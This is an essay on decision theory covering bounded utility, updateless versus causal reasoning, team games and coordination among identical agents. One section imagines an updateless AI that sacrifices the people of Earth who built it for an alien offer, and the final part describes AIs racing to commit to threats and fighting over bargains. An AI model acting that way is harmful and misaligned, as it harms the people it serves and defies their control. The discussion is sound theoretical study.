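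Christiano considers rejecting the principle that improving every part of a lottery improves the whole. He finds this unsatisfying because an agent that treats all infinitely good lotteries as incomparable no longer cares about getting an extra dollar in every possible world. One reader replied that unbounded utility is fine as long as very good and very bad events are unlikely enough for expected utilities to converge. Christiano answered that his actual beliefs don't seem to satisfy this condition, because he can think of many ways the universe might contain vastly more happy people than expected, and their probabilities don't fall as fast as the numbers of people rise. He also thinks it would be odd to allow only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, because if you might face any of infinitely many decisions, your parents' choices about how to raise you had infinitely many possible outcomes.

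He concludes that people committed to unbounded utilities should probably stop describing uncertainty with probabilities. That would leave both UDT and CDT without their formulas. The reader's condition is also harder for UDT to meet. An updating agent might start with a prior under which the sums never converge and then learn that it lives in a world with modest stakes. A UDT agent keeps using the prior, so its sums have to converge from the start.

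Bounded utility has a cost of its own. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory gives up any sure thing for a tiny enough chance of something enormously better.
- A timid theory allows someone to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
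- A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

An agent with a bounded function is timid. The one with a *k* of a million dollars won't risk $700,000 on a fair coin for any prize, and it also declines more extreme bets that look obviously worth taking. Some people reply that they value more life or happiness without limit, and that a theorem is no reason to change what they value. Many people do feel this way, but the contradiction comes from their own preferences, not from a formula imposed on them, so they still have to give something up.

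### A bound on each world or on the total

There are two ways to bound a UDT agent's utility, and they give different answers. Both start from the weighted sum that an agent with independent preferences about each world can use to score a list of histories:

S = *p*₁ · *u*₁ + *p*₂ · *u*₂ + …

One way to bound the utility function is to bound each *u* before adding, as in the exponential example. The other is to leave each *u* unbounded and bound the total, by making the utility of the whole list *g*(S), where *g* is an increasing function that levels off.

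If the agent's policy fixes the whole list, bounding the total doesn't affect its choice. Because *g* is increasing, the policy with the highest S also has the highest *g*(S). Suppose *g*(S) = 1 − exp(−S/100), with S measured in dollars gained. Paying Omega gives S = 4,950 and refusing gives S = 0, so the agent pays. An agent that applied the same function within each world would refuse.

For the same reason, bounding the total does not stop improbable worlds from determining which policy is best. If refusing Omega has the highest S because of the lizards' trillions, it also has the highest *g*(S). The bound also doesn't help when the sum does not converge, because there is then no S to put into *g*. To deal with either problem while keeping the weighted sum, the agent has to bound each world's utility separately.

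Bounding the total does matter when the agent doesn't know which list its policy would produce. It then averages *g*(S) over the possible lists, and a *g* that levels off makes the agent cautious. The agent therefore treats coins and digits of pi differently, which is odd. With a coin, the list contains a heads world and a tails world, and S already combines them. If Omega uses a digit of pi that the agent hasn't worked out, there is only one world, and the agent is unsure how that world's program will run. Under the policy of paying, S is then equally likely to be 10,000 or −100.

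| What Omega uses | Agent with a bound on each world | Agent with a bound on the total |
|---|---|---|
| A coin | Refuses | Pays |
| An unknown digit of pi | Refuses | Refuses |

(Both agents use the exponential function with a constant of $100.)

Doubts about Omega's honesty have a similar effect. Suppose the agent assigns probability *h* to Omega paying out on heads. Paying has an S of 4,950 if Omega would pay out and −50 if it wouldn't. An agent that doesn't bound the total pays if *h* is above 1 percent. For an agent that uses this *g*, the threshold is 39 percent, provided it treats the doubt as uncertainty about how a given world runs. If it lists honest and dishonest Omegas as separate worlds, the threshold returns to 1 percent. According to *Towards a New Decision Theory*, weights cover uncertainty about which program the world corresponds to, so the theory does distinguish the two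 kinds of doubt. But it is hard to see why that distinction should make an agent more cautious.

A bounded total can also make the agent's choice depend on things it can't affect. Suppose that Omega uses a digit of pi, that *g*(S) = S/(S + 50), and that S includes a fixed amount from things the agent can't affect. The agent refuses to pay if the fixed amount is $120 but pays if it is $500. The agent therefore has to find out how much value there is elsewhere before it can decide whether to pay the $100.

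Philosophers already discuss a version of this problem. If someone wants there to be many happy people throughout history, but with diminishing returns, then whether they should take a gamble to help people today may depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, counts this dependence among the severe problems faced by anyone who rejects tiny chances of enormous value. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examines both Wilkinson's argument and an earlier one by Beckstead and Thomas about strange dependence on space and time. For a UDT agent with a bounded total, the relevant facts also include events in possible worlds that its observations have ruled out.

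The exponential function avoids this because adding a fixed amount multiplies the gain and the loss by the same factor. Among smooth increasing functions, only exponential and linear ones have this property. Neither is bounded in both directions if outcomes can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, so an agent whose total utility is bounded above and below can't always ignore what it can't affect. If each world's utility is bounded separately, events in other worlds add the same amount to every policy's score and so don't affect the choice, though the Egyptians in the agent's own world may still matter.

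### Tom, Eve and the size of the universe

In 2014 Dai described a trade between Tom and Eve, in which Tom cares much more about large worlds than Eve does. Tom is a total utilitarian, so he wants as much happiness in the universe as possible, and he cares about the far future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. Neither knows how much computation the universe can support, which limits how many lives it could eventually contain. They give even odds to 10¹²⁰ operations and to at least 3^^^3, which is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below it.

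| Size of the universe | What Tom and Eve agree |
|---|---|
| 10¹²⁰ operations | Tom gives Eve everything he owns, $1 million |
| At least 3^^^3 operations | Eve gives Tom $100,000 |

Eve likes these terms because she stands to gain ten times what she might lose. Tom likes them because a good future in the larger universe would be so valuable that he wants every extra dollar there to make it more likely. Dai made up the odds for illustration, but the best current guess is that the universe is the smaller kind, in which case Tom would have to hand over his million.

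Many people are unsure whether Tom or Eve is right. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed handling such uncertainty with an imaginary parliament, in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. Dai noticed that these delegates would make the same trade. Those who care about filling the universe with happy lives would give up votes in small universes for votes in large ones. Since the universe seems to be small, someone who follows UDT should perhaps act as if the trade had taken place, and stop caring much about how many lives the universe could hold. Dai found that he still cared, and wrote that his delegates had either never met or weren't clever enough to make the deal.

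This resembles Omega's game, with Tom, the total utilitarian part of a person, being asked to pay in the small universe. Whether he would have agreed depends on his utility function. Suppose a dollar buys the same small increase in the chance of a good future in either universe. Tom then accepts only if a good future in the large universe is worth more than ten times as much as one in the small universe. If his utility is unbounded, it is. But if his utility within each universe is bounded, and a good future in the small one already reaches a tenth of the maximum, no larger universe can be worth more than ten times as much, so he declines the trade and keeps his million. A bound on his total utility across both universes wouldn't have this effect if he counted them as two worlds in one list.

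One reader objected that the parliament should make deals that respond to what people later discover, not give power away unconditionally. The trade between Tom and Eve does respond to a discovery, the size of the universe. Another reader saw no theoretical reason against such deals but pointed out a problem with timing. If the delegates decide one action at a time, they miss trades between earlier and later choices. If they settle everything at the start, they need a way to account for what the person later learns about ethics, perhaps by agreeing in advance on what to do for each way the person's moral views could change.

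A third suggestion was that the parliament is a poor model of how people think, or should think. Dai said the result had made him more sceptical of it, but that the same problem would affect other ways of handling moral uncertainty. Without trades between theories, a person will sometimes choose one option even though another is at least as good according to every theory.

The most practical objection is that ordinary updating already gives similar advice. Consider a philanthropist who splits her money between helping people now and improving the far future. If she learns that the universe is huge, the far future becomes a better use of her money, and if she learns that it is small, helping people now does, so she needs no imaginary bargain to change her spending. The same reader doubted that people could keep the other side of the deal, because anyone who made huge sacrifices for the far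 future might soon be too worn out to work for it. These are good reasons for most people to ignore the trade, but it doesn't always agree with updating. When the universe turns out to be small, updating leads her to give the far future less only because less is at stake there, whereas the trade could require her to give it almost nothing, even if she still thinks it matters more.

If Tom's utility function is unbounded, he also has trouble stopping at this trade. If there is any chance that the universe can support infinitely many operations, he should be willing to give up his influence in every finite universe for more influence in the infinite ones. One of Dai's readers argued that this chance makes the expected number of operations infinite. Another replied that, by the same reasoning, every action has some chance of infinitely good and infinitely bad results, so nobody could calculate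 the expected utility of any action.

Dai later conceded in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* that a total utilitarian might not accept the argument from the trade, and could instead look for ways to influence much larger universes, for example if one of them is simulating ours. He wasn't sure whether this was another case of letting a tiny chance of an enormous gain dominate the decision.

*Universes can specialize* (2026) describes such deals more generally. People who don't yet know their circumstances might agree to have more power in futures where more is at stake by their own standards. Risk-averse people might prefer an agreement that makes their results less variable, while those who care in proportion to scale would accept more variation for a higher average. Under such an agreement, people with tightly bounded values would tend to give up influence in the largest universes and gain it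 in smaller ones.

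## Would agents with the same goals choose the same policy?

Tom and Eve have to bargain because they want different things. Agents that want exactly the same outcome have nothing to bargain over, but they can still fail to carry out the same plan. Economists have studied such groups, which they call teams, since the 1950s. As the economist Theodore Groves describes the theory, the members of a team may base their decisions on different information, but they share a goal, so nobody needs an incentive to cooperate.

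### The best joint policy is an equilibrium

In a common-payoff game, every player assigns the same utility to each outcome. A joint policy is a list with one policy for each player. It is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

In any common-payoff game, a joint policy with the highest expected payoff is a Nash equilibrium. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, credit this result to the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, and call it obvious. The proof is short:

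1. Let π\* be a joint policy with the highest expected payoff, U(π\*).
2. Suppose one player could gain by switching to another policy while the rest kept to π\*. That player's payoff is everyone's payoff, so the switch would produce a joint policy worth more than U(π\*).
3. No joint policy is worth more than U(π\*), so no player can gain by switching.

Step 2 relies on the players having a common payoff. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, where their payoffs differ, either player can gain at the other's expense by abandoning mutual cooperation. The proof also assumes that the players share a prior, since otherwise they might disagree about which joint policy is best.

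The converse of the result is false, because an equilibrium can be worse than the best joint policy. In a simple example from Vladimir Slepnev, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two buttons. If both press button 1, each wins $100. If both press button 2, each wins $200. If they press different buttons, they get nothing. They do best if both press button 2, but if Bob is going to press button 1, Alice would give up $100 by pressing button 2.

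### Can one agent adopt UDT alone?

Slepnev used the basic result to defend UDT. He argued that if all the players in a common-payoff game follow UDT, they form an equilibrium that gives everyone the highest possible expected utility. He concluded that an agent could adopt UDT without assuming that the other players use it.

For years Slepnev had told people that nobody could use UDT in real life, because they would have to prove detailed theorems about other people's minds to find out how their choices were linked. His new argument suggested a simpler rule for common-payoff games: each player works out the simplest equilibrium that maximises everyone's expected utility, and does their part in it however their beliefs change during the game. The other players only have to be rational enough, not copies of you, and they have no reason to cheat. The rule doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma,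 which Slepnev considered a good sign, since cooperating there requires some proof that the other player won't cheat.

But the equilibrium gives each player a reason to do their part only if the others do theirs. Another reader pointed out that an agent shouldn't follow the best joint policy if everyone else has settled on a different one. In the button game, Alice should press button 2 only if she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that Bob will. Slepnev agreed that she would be "justified in assuming" that the others follow UDT, but her choice still depends on that assumption. He added that he kept changing his mind about the idea.

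An agent can follow UDT even if the other players don't, but UDT may then not recommend the agent's part in the best joint policy, because the prior it uses to judge policies includes beliefs about the other players. If Alice's prior makes it nearly certain that Bob will press button 1 whatever she does, then under UDT she should press button 1 too. Slepnev's rule recommends something different, but following it is a good idea only when the other players are likely to follow it too.

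Armstrong (2011) finds the same dependence on other players when he extends reasoning about identical copies to non-identical agents. His anthropic decision theory relies on "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how the agents' decisions are connected that come true if the agents hold them. A group that shares such a belief can act as one, but an agent that holds it alone is mistaken. He presents the theory as a practical way to achieve certain gains, not as the ideal theory of rational choice.

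### When updating undoes a shared plan

A puzzle by the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh shows how a group can agree on a plan and then abandon it, even though nobody's goals have changed. In the version in *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, ten people who all want to help the same charity go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads, one of them, chosen at random, becomes a "decider". On tails, nine of them do. The organiser tells each person whether they are a decider, but not who else is. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay", and the organiser makes a donation that depends on the coin and their answers.

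| Deciders' answers | Heads: one decider | Tails: nine deciders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say "yea" | $100 | $1,000 | $550 |
| All say "nay" | $700 | $700 | $700 |

If the deciders disagree, the charity gets nothing. Before the toss, the group should therefore agree to say "nay".

Now suppose you learn that you are a decider. This was nine times as likely on tails as on heads, so you update to a 90 percent probability of tails. Saying "yea" now seems to be worth

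0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910

which is more than the $700 for "nay". Every decider can do this sum, whichever way the coin fell. If they all act on it, they all say "yea" and the charity gets $550 on average instead of $700. The deciders agree with each other, but not with the plan they all supported a few minutes earlier.

Readers explained the mistake in several ways. One is that the $910 is an average over only the cases in which you are a decider, and you are a decider only half the time. When you aren't one, the coin probably fell heads, and a policy of saying "yea" is worth only 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $190. The average of $910 and $190 is $550, the same value as in the original plan.

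One reader imagined giving each decider a rock and letting an outsider make the decision after opening one door. If the outsider picks a door at random and finds a rock behind it, "yea" really is worth $910. If there is no rock, the outsider can say "nay" and get $700. Saying "yea" after finding a rock and "nay" otherwise therefore averages $805. The group can't use this policy, because people without rocks have no say. At least one person always has a rock, so a decision being made by someone with a rock is no evidence about the coin.

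Another reader divided the donation among the deciders who caused it. A decider's share from "yea" is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110, and a share from "nay" is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. These are one fifth of $550 and $700, so the updated sum favors the original plan. In the $910 sum, each of the nine deciders was credited with the whole $1,000.

A CDT agent avoids the mistake in a different way. It holds the other deciders' answers fixed, since it can't affect them, and gets these values after updating:

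| What the other deciders would say | Value of "yea" | Value of "nay" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yea" | $910 | $70 |
| "Nay" | $10 | $700 |

The agent keeps to the plan if it expects the others to. If it alone changed its answer, the deciders would disagree on tails and it would gain nothing there. It gets the $910 figure only by assuming the others will switch too.

An EDT agent can suppose this if it treats its own answer as evidence about the other deciders' answers. Let *x* be the probability that the other eight deciders, if there are any, all give the same answer it does. "Yea" is then worth 10 + 900*x* dollars and "nay" is worth 70 + 630*x*, so the agent abandons the plan when *x* is above two ninths. The evidential agent breaks the agreement because it also updates, the same combination that led an agent to press Fallenstein's harmful button.

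For CDT agents with a common payoff, updating is harmless as long as an agent's response to an observation affects the payoff only in worlds where the agent makes that observation. The expected payoff of an agent's policy is then a sum with a separate term for each observation, so the best policy consists of the best act given each observation. This condition fails in Omega's game, because what the agent would do on tails determines what happens on heads.

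Fallenstein gives a higher-stakes example in *SUDT*. Omega gathers a million people and tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. On heads, it asks all of them to choose H or T. On tails, it asks only one of them, chosen at random. Humanity survives if everyone who is asked names the side the coin landed on. The policy of choosing T saves humanity 99.9 percent of the time. But anyone Omega asks will update to odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favor of heads, because being asked was so unlikely on tails. If they also expect everyone to reason as they do, they choose H, and humanity dies out 99.9 percent of the time.

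Fallenstein answers that someone who relies on this link between the choices has to apply it to everyone Omega might ask. If the coin fell tails and Omega asked someone else, that person will reason the same way and reach the same decision. Choosing H is therefore linked to H being chosen in all the worlds where Omega asks another person, and the argument for H leaves those worlds out.

### Two numbered copies

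Agents can also miss the best joint policy even if they don't update. In the problem that led Dai to revise UDT, Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing otherwise. Both copies care equally about the total.

In the first version of UDT, the copy that hears "1" asks what would follow if its program returned A on that input, and what would follow if it returned B. The answer depends on what the program would return on "2". Dai considered two possibilities:

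- If returning A on "1" implies returning A on "2", then by symmetry B implies B. Both outputs seem to be worth nothing, although the copies could have won $20 between them.
- If returning A on "1" implies returning B on "2", then by symmetry B implies A. Both outputs seem to win, so the copy may as well choose A. But the other copy reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

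Under the revised theory, UDT 1.1, the agent sets its number aside and compares complete policies.

| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on both numbers | A | A | $0 |
| B on both numbers | B | B | $0 |
| A on 1, B on 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B on 1, A on 2 | B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. If both copies run the same program, they break the tie the same way, for instance by taking the first in alphabetical order, and so choose the same policy. Each then looks up its own number and takes the action the policy assigns to that number. Because their numbers differ, the copies act differently, as the game requires.

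McAllister defended the first version in a discussion with Nesov. Let M be the function that represents the agent's beliefs about what would follow from each output. McAllister showed that the copies always choose different letters if M is certain and accurate, and would also have been accurate about the output the agent doesn't choose. But two such functions exist, one for each winning policy, and something still has to select between them. Nesov objected that nothing in the problem would justify the agent in being certain of either.

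Slepnev argued that the problem would remain even without ties. If both copies preferred "A on 1, B on 2" to the reverse, there would be no tie, but a proof-based version of UDT could still fail to prove that returning A on "1" leads to any particular utility, because the utility also depends on the response to "2". In another of his examples, an experimenter tells Alice and Bob which button to press. Each wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. The proof-based first version of UDT has trouble here too, since the two may hear different instructions. A CDT agent would obey, because obeying pays more whatever the other player does.

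*UDT1.01* treats the versions of an agent in different situations as players in one large game. If none of them updates, they all have the same utility function. An agent using the first version of UDT behaves like a player who considers only its own move, so it can end up in a poor equilibrium. UDT 1.1 avoids this by choosing all the players' moves at once. If the agent's versions update, each cares only about its own branch, so they no longer share a payoff. The heads and tails selves of a CDT agent facing Omega are in this position.

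Choosing a whole policy at once takes a lot of computation, though. Over ten steps with two possible observations at each, an agent can have about a thousand different histories. If it has two possible acts after each history, there are more than 10³⁰⁰ policies to compare. *UDT1.01* adds that there is no good shortcut without restrictions on the environment, since an environment could reward only one of these policies and punish all the rest. Agents that have to approximate may choose different policies even if there is a single best one.

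### Choosing among equally good policies

Dai described his repair as straightforward when all the agents have the same source code and preferences. Having the same preferences alone is not enough. Suppose copy 1 breaks ties alphabetically and copy 2 breaks them in reverse alphabetical order. Copy 1 adopts "A on 1, B on 2" and chooses A. Copy 2 adopts "B on 1, A on 2" and also chooses A. They get nothing, even though both follow UDT 1.1 with the same prior and utility function and each carries out its part of a best joint policy.

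Emmons and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile. One group of passengers needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The payoffs are common to both taxis:

| | Mobile drives home | Mobile drives to work |
|---|---|---|
| Auto drives home | 1 | 2 |
| Auto drives to work | 2 | 1 |

The taxis do best by splitting up, which they can do in two ways. If they must both use the same probabilities, they do best by each tossing a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average. This is also a Nash equilibrium, since a taxi facing a coin-tosser earns 1.5 on average whatever it does. Both taxis have to change their behavior to get from 1.5 to 2.

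A small difference between the taxis can solve the problem. In another version, Auto has a permit only for the workplace and Mobile only for the residential area, so there is a single best joint policy, and ordinary step-by-step improvement leads to it. Numbered licence plates would also help if each taxi could see the other's, because both could then follow the policy "go to work if your number is lower". Emmons and colleagues note that the game of choosing plans is symmetric when the players must choose before learning their roles and each is equally likely to get any role, even if the roles are very different. Dai's copies are in this position before they hear their numbers.

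Exact copies with no labels, no randomness and identical surroundings can't take different roles. Letting them talk doesn't help, since they would send each other the same message. If they can toss independent coins, they can use a method from distributed computing in which each copy generates a random number and sends it to the other, and the copy with the lower number takes the first role. With ten tosses each, their numbers have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching.

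Trying to coordinate isn't always worthwhile. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots each choose *a*, *b* or *c*. They earn 1 if all choose *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*, and nothing otherwise. If the robots must all use the same probabilities, their best chance of earning the higher prize is about 39 percent, when each chooses *b* a tenth of the time and *c* otherwise. They do better by all choosing *a*, and this would be true unless the higher prize were more than about 2.6.

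### Which shared policies are stable?

The coin-tossing taxis and the robots that choose *a* are examples of a general theorem. A joint policy is symmetric if players in interchangeable positions use the same probabilities. It is locally optimal if no small change that keeps it symmetric would raise the payoff. Emmons and colleagues prove that in a common-payoff game every locally optimal symmetric policy is a Nash equilibrium, so no player can raise the payoff by changing only its own policy, even by a large amount.

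To see why, suppose one player could gain *g* on average by switching to some action, and all *n* players in that position shift a small probability δ onto it. The chance that exactly one of them behaves differently as a result is roughly *n*δ, while the chance that two or more do is proportional to δ², which is far smaller. The payoff therefore rises by about *n*δ*g*, so the original policy can't have been locally optimal. This is close to the argument that a forgetful driver has no reason to depart from his best policy.

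The theorem holds approximately if the goals are only approximately the same. If the players' payoffs differ by at most ε, no player can gain more than a fixed multiple of ε by deviating from the policy. The multiple depends on the game.

The coin-tossing taxis' policy is not stable when several players change at once. If Auto drives to work 51 percent of the time instead of 50, Mobile should always drive home. Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside certain degenerate games, a locally optimal symmetric policy can withstand small joint changes of this kind exactly when nobody randomises, as with the robots that all choose *a*.

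To measure how often instability arises, the team generated games with two to five players and two to five actions, 100 for each combination, and searched for the best symmetric policy in each. When the payoffs were random, the best policy they found was unstable in 36 to 60 percent of games, depending on their size, because it involved randomising. When the highest payoffs always went to players who chose the same action, the best policy they found was never unstable.

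The searches often ended at different policies. A single run from a random starting point reached the best known policy up to 93 percent of the time in small random games, but as little as 24 percent of the time in some larger games and in coordination games. Each run adjusted the whole team's policy, so this didn't test whether separate agents would agree. But it suggests that agents who each improve a plan locally from their own starting point would often arrive at different plans.

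According to *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015), Radner proved in 1962 that each problem in a class of team problems with smooth and strictly convex costs has only one equilibrium, and that this equilibrium is the best joint policy. (A cost is strictly convex if a weighted average of two different plans always costs less than the same weighted average of their costs.) Suppose two engineers each set a dial, at *x* and *y*, and share a cost of (*x* + *y* − 10)² + *x*² + *y*². They take turns choosing the best setting given the other's dial. If the second dial starts at 0, the first engineer chooses 5. The second then moves to 2.5, the first to 3.75 and the second to 3.125, and both dials approach 3⅓, the best joint setting.

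If the cost were only (*x* + *y* − 10)², it would no longer be strictly convex, and any pair of settings that adds up to 10 would be best. If one engineer had 3 and 7 in mind and set 3, while a colleague had 5 and 5 in mind and set 5, they would miss the target by 2. Radner's result also requires that no member's actions affect what another member observes. Without this condition, as Gupta and colleagues explain, even small team problems can be very hard to solve, and some have no best joint policy.

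When several choices are equally good, people often try to coordinate by picking whatever stands out, but this is unreliable. *Coordination* (Wang, 2025) gives the results of a matching game that *GAMES* magazine ran for its readers in 1989. Bill Cosby was the most popular choice, picked by 1,489 readers, but 1,155 chose the businessman Lee Iacocca and 656 chose Pee-wee Herman.

### What causal reasoners would do

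CDT agents with a common payoff will stay in any equilibrium they expect the others to stay in. The best joint policy is an equilibrium, but so are many worse ones.

| Game | Best joint policy | A worse one that CDT agents would also keep to |
|---|---|---|
| Slepnev's buttons | Both press 2: $200 each | Both press 1: $100 each |
| Psy-Kosh's problem | "Nay": $700 | "Yea": $550 |
| Dai's numbered copies | Different letters: $10 each | Each tosses a coin: $5 each on average |
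| Identical taxis | One goes home, one to work: 2 | Each tosses a coin: 1.5 on average |
| Ten robots | One *b*, nine *c*: just over 1 | All *a*: 1 |

Which policy CDT agents choose depends on what they expect of each other. Suppose a CDT decider in Psy-Kosh's problem is sure that the others would all give the same answer but doesn't know which. It says "yea" if it thinks there is more than about a 45 percent chance that they would say "yea". CDT agents could therefore all say "yea" because each thinks the others probably accept the fallacious $910 argument, even if none of them does.

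Coin-tossing arrangements are fragile in a different way. A CDT taxi facing a coin-tosser is indifferent between its options, so it has no reason to prefer tossing a coin itself. If each taxi suspects that the other is slightly more likely to choose work, both drive home and earn 1.

If the agents can talk, they are much more likely to choose the best joint policy. Because they all want the same result, an agent who proposes that policy has no reason to lie. Once the others believe that the team will follow the proposal, each does best by following it too. CDT agents only need to settle on one proposal, for instance by agreeing that the first to speak decides, and don't need a contract. They then do as well in all five games as agents that follow UDT 1.1.

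Talking doesn't help CDT agents with the same goal do better in Omega's deal. Suppose ten of them all want a hospital to have as much money as possible, and Omega offers them a joint version of the deal. On tails, it asks each of them for $100 of the hospital's money. On heads, it gives the hospital $10,000 for each agent that it predicts would have paid on tails. Before the toss, all ten want the group to pay on tails, because that policy gains the hospital $49,500 on average. Once they learn that the coin landed tails, all ten refuse, as a lone CDT agent would, whatever they expect the others to do (unless they think they might be simulations). Ten UDT agents with the same goal and a prior from before the toss would all pay, without needing to discuss it.

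## When do agents with the same stated goal still act differently?

The ten agents who share Omega's deal all want money for the same hospital. If they worked for ten different hospitals, and each followed the instruction "get as much money as possible for my hospital", their instructions would match word for word, but they would compete for the same donors.

An indexical goal, such as one about "my welfare" or "the world I am in", refers to the agent who holds it. Agents with the same indexical goal usually want different things, so they aren't playing a common-payoff game, and the best joint policy for the group need not be an equilibrium. Dai counts two agents as having the same values only if they care about exactly the same things. A reader discussing Richard Ngo's *Distributed vs centralized agents* illustrated this with two robots that face each other and are identical in code and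 construction. If each wants to protect "me", they have different utility functions in Dai's sense, because each wants to protect a different robot.

### The world the agent comes from

An indexical goal can lead an updateless agent to sacrifice the people who built it. One LessWrong writer imagined an AI whose goal is the welfare of creatures in "the world I'm from". Copies of this AI run on Earth and on an alien planet, with a million times as many on the alien planet. The aliens will create a utopia on their planet if the AI follows a certain policy, S. Following S on Earth would mean giving up the utopia the AI could have built there, and might kill everyone. The AI on Earth values a utopia on Earth at 10, the AIs on the alien planet value a utopia there at 1, and anything else is worth 0.

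If the AI's prior makes it equally likely to be any of the copies, it is almost certain to be on the alien planet. By that prior, S is worth

0.999999 × 1 + 0.000001 × 0 ≈ 1

and building a utopia on Earth is worth

0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 10 = 0.00001

Under UDT, the AI therefore follows S, even when it can see that it is on Earth. It doesn't take a million copies to get this result. With these utilities, anything more than ten alien copies for each one on Earth is enough. (The aliens' offer has to depend on what the AI does on Earth. Otherwise its best policy would be to follow S on their planet and build a utopia on this one.)

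| What the AI cares about | Value of S | Value of building on Earth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The world I'm from", judged by the prior | About 1 | 0.00001 | S |
| "The world I'm from", after learning that this is Earth | 0 | 10 | Build |
| Earth, wherever the AI is | 0 | 10 | Build |
| Both planets | 1 | 10 | Build |

The AI gives up the larger utopia for the smaller one only if it has an indexical goal and is updateless. An updateless AI that cares about both planets turns the aliens down, because the number of copies on each planet doesn't change how much welfare there is.

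Another participant defended the AI's choice, arguing that the AI represents a coalition of all the agents it might have been, weighted by the prior. If the aliens can offer this coalition more than Earth can, S is a fair trade that the AI would have accepted before learning where it was. On this view, anyone who dislikes the result is objecting to the AI's values, because a high prior weight on the alien planet has the same effect as caring about it a great deal.

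That may be a good defence of UDT, but it doesn't help the people on Earth, who always knew which planet they meant and get nothing from the trade. The obvious remedy is to make the AI certain from the start that it is on Earth, but the writer who proposed the example thought it would be very hard to specify a prior that picks out Earth as people imagine it. An AI that was sure of its location before it had seen anything might also reason badly about other matters.

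The coalition's defender suggested letting the AI update on what its goal refers to while staying updateless about everything else. An AI that wakes up on Earth would learn that "the world I'm from" means Earth, and would then care only about Earth. Its copies on the alien planet would care only about that planet. Similarly, children pick up values from the people around them and don't go on serving the values they might have picked up elsewhere.

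Learning what a goal means is hard to keep separate from ordinary updating. Suppose a predictor puts $1,000 in one box and $10 in another if it expects the agent to take only one box, and otherwise leaves both empty. The agent can see the $1,000. It may reason that it cares only about "the world I'm from", that this world evidently has money in both boxes, and that it should therefore take both. A predictor that foresees this reasoning leaves both boxes empty. The agent ends up updating on everything, because it can treat any fact about its surroundings as a clue to what its goal means.

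The proposal may also be unstable, because an AI that expects to update later has a reason to rewrite itself first. And it may not be clear which facts belong to the goal and which to the prior, because only the product of a probability and a utility affects what an agent chooses. The proposer knew about both problems but still found it appealing that AIs could learn their goals first and bargain afterwards, provided each could tell how the other's decisions were connected to its own.

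### The same goal with different priors

Replacing "my hospital" with the hospital's name removes this source of disagreement, but agents who want the same outcome may still have different priors. Suppose Omega tosses a coin. On tails, it asks two agents for $100 each of the hospital's money. On heads, it gives the hospital $20,000, but only if both agents would have paid on tails. One agent's prior gives heads a probability of 1/2, while the other's gives it 1/200 because that agent thinks Omega uses a trick coin. If both agents would pay, the hospital gains $9,900 on average under the first prior and loses $99 under the second. If each agent assumes the other shares its prior, the first pays and the second refuses. The hospital then loses $100 on tails and would have received nothing on heads, so it does worse than if both had refused.

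The agents could settle this disagreement by looking up the coin's record, since a UDT agent's policy can depend on what it reads there. Disagreements about worlds their observations have ruled out are harder to settle. Two CDT agents who give different prior probabilities to Demski's Lizard World will agree about it as soon as they notice they are on Earth, but two UDT agents may keep recommending different policies forever.

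For the same reason, as Soto warns, updateless agents may disagree about when to respond to each other's behavior. He compares them to people who bargain with different ideas of what is fair.

### Commitment races

In games like Chicken, agents also have a motive to settle on a policy quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes what can go wrong among agents who consider only the consequences of their options, not how those options came about. Such an agent makes a threat whenever it expects the threat to work, and gives in to one whenever that is the best response. So whoever commits first can control what the others do, but two agents that commit at the same time can end up like drivers in Chicken who have both thrown out their steering wheels and cannot swerve.

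An agent that can work out what another will do may respond to a commitment the other hasn't yet made, so the "first" commitment doesn't have to be the earliest in time. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad he couldn't really bind himself to it.

His main example involves two AIs that both resolve to punish bullies. The first thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have got. Suppose the first AI can gain at most 1 − *x*² if the second gains *x*. The Nash solution gives the first AI about 0.67 and the second 0.58, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 0.62. If each AI insists on what its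 own rule gives it, the demands are 0.67 and 0.62, which no division can satisfy. Each AI sees the other as the bully, and they go to war over a difference of about 0.05.

Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents who foresee this each have a reason to commit first, though they would all benefit from waiting and thinking for longer. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), gives the example of two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could add a promise to back down if the demands turn out to be incompatible, but that would invite the other to demand more, so each may prefer to leave the promise out.

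### Would capable agents find a way out?

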